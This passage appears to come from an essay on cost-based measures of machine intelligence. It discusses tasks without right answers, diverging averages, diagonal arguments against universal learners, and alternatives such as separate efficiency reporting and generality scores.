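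Testing the student on new questions without the tutor shows what the student can do alone. Choi applies a similar idea to the rulebook in Searle's Chinese room. A programmer, a linguist or a whole culture had to understand Chinese to write the book, but the finished book can produce answers to questions its author never considered. Choi therefore locates the intelligence in the book, which fits Block's distinction between designing a machine and writing its responses.

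An evaluator can add work done outside the system, such as a tutor's, to the cost, but the score then no longer describes the system alone. It is also hard to know where to stop, because the tutor's teachers did work that could be counted too.

### Tasks with no right answer

A measure that covers every expressible task has to include tasks with no right answer, tasks with unlimited costs and tasks that no system can do. An evaluator who chooses a list of tasks can leave these out.

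A cost-based measure applies only when responses can be marked reliably. Some questions, such as "Was Hamlet mad?", have no agreed answer. Others, such as "How many grains of sand lay on Brighton beach at noon on 1 January 1900?", have a right answer that nobody can check. One way to test whether a response can be marked reliably is to give it to two independent judges with the same marking scheme. If they disagree or can't reach a verdict, the measure doesn't apply to that response.

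The question about Hamlet becomes a task only when someone adds a scoring rule. If every expressible task counts, the version where "yes" is right and the version where "no" is right both count. Their descriptions are almost equally long, so even a measure that favours simple tasks may give them similar weights. If the weights are equal and the system can't see which rule applies, either answer is right in one version and wrong in the other, so the pair can't distinguish between two systems. If the system can see the rule, the pair tests only whether it can read that rule.

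Choi limits the paper's claims about meaning to domains where someone can specify what counts as correct, and Smith limits his test to answers that a computer can check. These restrictions are sensible, but they exclude much of what people value in conversation and art. An evaluator can include such tasks by appointing a judge, and the score then measures how well a system satisfies that judge.

### Averages that never settle

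Number the tasks 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give task $k$ a weight of $2^{-k}$. If a system needs $3^k$ steps for task $k$, its average cost is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}2^{-k}\,3^k=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\left(\frac32\right)^k=\infty$$

The first ten tasks contribute 170 steps to the average, the first twenty contribute about 9,970, and the average over all tasks is infinite. A second system that needs half as many steps on every task also has an infinite average, so the measure can't rank it above the first. The difference between their averages is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

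A cost-based measure applies only if the sum of the costs approaches a finite limit as the evaluator adds tasks. This is always true for error rates, because no system can get more than 100 percent of its answers wrong. If a cost has no upper limit, as with time, the sum may grow indefinitely.

Weights of $4^{-k}$ would repair this example by making the average 3, but only because the costs grow at a known rate. The mathematician Peter de Blanc (2007) proved a general limit in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, which deals with utility, a measure of how good an outcome is. When the environments include every computable one, a utility that a program can compute has a finite average if and only if it is bounded, meaning that it can't grow beyond some fixed size. The theorem assumes that a program can also compute a positive lower limit for each environment's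 weight, which is true of Legg and Hutter's weights. A cost is a utility with the sign reversed, so no weights of this kind give an unbounded computable cost a finite average.

The proof uses $B(x)$, the largest number that any of the first $x$ programs on a list of all programs outputs when each is given the same input. $B(x)$ grows so fast that no program can compute an upper bound on it for every $x$. Therefore, however fast the weights shrink, infinitely many environments have utilities large enough to offset their small weights. Each of these environments changes the sum by at least 1, so the sum never converges.

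*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extended the result to agents that act repeatedly and whose utility depends on everything they will ever perceive. If that utility is computable and has neither an upper nor a lower limit, the expected utility of every policy is undefined, so the agent can't use it to choose between policies. De Blanc considers bounding the utility perhaps the simplest fix, and Legg and Hutter's limit of 1 on total reward does bound it.

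Capping a cost hides every difference above the cap. With a cap of 1,000 steps, a system that improves from a million steps to 2,000 gets no credit. De Blanc also suggests considering fewer environments, but that gives up the aim of including everything. Another of De Blanc's suggestions, using a utility that no program can compute, would be of little use to an evaluator.

Even a finite average can be misleading. *Average-Case Complexity* presents a proof by Li and Vitányi that, with weights based on Kolmogorov complexity, doing well on average is as hard as doing well in the worst case. An input gets a substantial weight if it has a short description, and "the 100-bit input on which this program is slowest" is a short description. If the program needs $2^{100}$ steps for that input, and the input has one ten-thousandth of the total weight, the average is more than $10^{26}$ steps.

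### Tasks that no system can get right

The task "Give an answer other than the one you will give" is easy to state and grade, but no system can do it, because whatever answer it gives is the one it was going to give. A lookup table with the right response to every expressible task would need an entry for this one, and every possible entry is wrong, so no such table can exist.

An evaluator can detect such a task by checking whether any response would have zero cost. If none would, one repair is to subtract the lowest possible cost from each response's cost. All systems then have an excess cost of zero on this task, but a "perfect" result now means only that the system did as well as possible.

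Excluding tasks that mention the system isn't enough. The repeater from the three-input world first guesses "no" and then always predicts that the next answer will match the last one. It is wrong every time on the sequence yes, no, yes, no, and so on, even though the sequence doesn't mention it. The contrarian, which predicts the opposite of the last answer, is wrong only the first time on that sequence, but it is wrong every time if the answer is always "yes".

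For any computable predictor, we can construct a sequence that it always predicts wrongly. We write down the opposite of its first prediction, show it that answer, write down the opposite of its second prediction, and so on. A program that can run the predictor can also produce this sequence. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* proves that the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. A measure that favours simple tasks therefore gives noticeable weight to the sequences that defeat simple predictors.

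### No learner for every learnable task

This method of doing the opposite at every step is called a diagonal construction. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, credits its use against learning machines to the philosopher Hilary Putnam and asks how common such failures are. In Belot's simplest case, a learner sees an endless yes-or-no sequence one answer at a time and succeeds if all its predictions are right from some point on.

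Every computable sequence is learnable in this sense, because some program predicts it correctly from the start. But no single program learns them all, because for each program the diagonal construction gives a computable sequence on which that program always fails. Belot quotes a related result from a textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David: "no learner can succeed on all learnable tasks".

If the sequences needn't be computable, each learner succeeds on only a tiny part of them. A successful learner predicts everything correctly after its last mistake, so its rule and the finite opening through that mistake determine the whole sequence. There are only countably many such openings, far fewer than the number of infinite sequences.

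Belot also proves that there is no best learner, because we can improve any learner by giving it one more sequence to look for. The new learner uses the old method after an even number of mistakes and predicts the extra sequence after an odd number, so it eventually settles on whichever method works. Each learner also has what Belot calls an "evil twin", which always predicts the opposite and succeeds only on sequences where the original fails.

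A more lenient standard allows infinitely many mistakes as long as their share of all predictions shrinks to zero. A learner that always says "yes" then succeeds on any sequence that is "yes" everywhere except possibly at positions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where the answers can be anything. There are as many of these sequences as there are infinite sequences in total, so counting no longer shows that success is rare.

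Belot uses a different notion of rarity, which can be explained with a game. Two players take turns adding answers to a sequence, and the second player tries to make the learner fail. On each turn, the second player can double the sequence's length by adding answers that the learner gets wrong. After each such turn, the learner has gotten at least half the answers wrong, so its share of mistakes never shrinks to zero and the second player wins, whatever the first does. If the learner is computable, this strategy is too, so the result still holds when every sequence has to be computable.

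These results don't need weights, unlike the no-free-lunch theorems for equally weighted tasks. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) classifies the no-free-lunch theorems as limits on induction, where finite experience leaves too many possibilities open, and contradictions from self-reference as limits on deduction. Belot's results are about induction, but the diagonal construction is a standard way of proving limits on deduction.

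One repair is to allow learners that aren't programs. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) calls a predictor universally reliable if it eventually predicts well on all computable patterns, including those with computable probabilities. It says this is "theoretically, not so hard to achieve" by mixing the predictions of all the possible patterns. Belot accepts the mathematical result but finds it less impressive than it looks, because no program can compute the predictions to a guaranteed accuracy. A program can only keep revising its estimates, which eventually approach the right values, with no way to determine how close they are.

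The other repair is to restrict the sequences. For example, a learner that knows each answer comes from a toss of the same biased coin can estimate the bias from the results. Belot regards any method of learning as a bet about what the world is like. A cost-based measure restricted in this way no longer covers every expressible task, and the evaluator has to say which bet the score rewards.

### Two numbers instead of one

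Reporting performance and efficiency separately reduces some of these problems. Djordjevic, the founder of a company that develops AI tools, recommends this because readers can't tell from a single ratio whether a system is very capable but slow to learn, or quick to learn but narrow.

In a toy example, an agent sees two bits and chooses between two actions. One bit determines the right action, and the other is noise. Three agents train for eight rounds. One stores only the useful bit, one stores a table of all four combinations, and one stores only the noise. Djordjevic then estimates how often they succeed in new environments with up to four noise bits.

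| Agent | Accuracy in training | Success in new environments | Useful bits gained per unit of energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule learner | 100% | 100% | 0.0625 |
| Lookup table | 100% | 54% | 0.0417 |
| Noise memorizer | 50% | 0% | 0 |

The unit of energy is Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. The table is less efficient than the rule learner because Djordjevic assumes that the table erases three bits per round and the rule learner erases two. The example therefore illustrates the two measures but isn't evidence that tables waste energy.

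A perfect table and an entirely wrong one both have a rate of improvement of zero, so only the performance figure distinguishes them. This is a good reason to report both numbers, but even together they don't distinguish a perfect table from a trained system that has finished learning.

Reporting performance separately from the resources used in learning doesn't always produce a ranking. If one system performs better and another learns with fewer resources, somebody has to decide which matters more. Separate reporting also doesn't help with infinite averages or tasks without right answers, because both measurements still require tasks that somebody can score.

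### Performance without "intelligence"

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue against using "intelligence" to evaluate AI systems. They distinguish three assumptions behind intelligence tests: that a system should do many kinds of task, that some fixed set of tasks represents intelligence, and that intelligence is a real property that explains success. They think an evaluator needs only the first. People who do well at one task often do well at others, but Dhar and colleagues argue that this could be because the tasks overlap, without any hidden common ability.

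Language models rank differently on the ARC-AGI puzzles and on LMArena, which measures human preferences. This is weak evidence against ARC-AGI, because a test of puzzle-solving needn't predict which answers people prefer. But it suggests that someone choosing a model for conversation shouldn't rely on a puzzle score.

Dhar and colleagues' alternative starts with a system's average performance over a stated task distribution. A lookup table with every correct answer gets the highest score, which is less of a problem if the score isn't called intelligence. But an average can hide important differences, they note, since one system might fail only easy tasks and another only hard ones. They therefore plot the success rate against difficulty and calculate a generality score of $1/S$, where $S$ measures how widely the system's successes spread across the levels of difficulty.

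An evaluator who reports a system's generality also has to report how difficult the tasks can get before the system fails. Under the generality formula, a system that solves everything up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder has a generality of about 1.2. A system that solves everything up to difficulty 10 has a generality of only 0.11, although it can do everything the weaker one can. Generality tends to zero as the limit rises, so a lookup table that solved every task would look less general than any system with a limit.

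Stating the distribution makes the choice of tasks visible, but the evaluator still has to make that choice. Dhar and colleagues ask for a diverse and representative sample, which requires someone to decide what it should represent. They also calculate that testing $n$ tasks with $m$ questions each reduces the sampling error roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{nm}$. This understates the error, because extra questions about the same tasks don't show how a system does on others. By this formula, a test with one task and a million questions would have an error of around a thousandth, but a calculator that answered a million arithmetic questions correctly could still fail every question about history.
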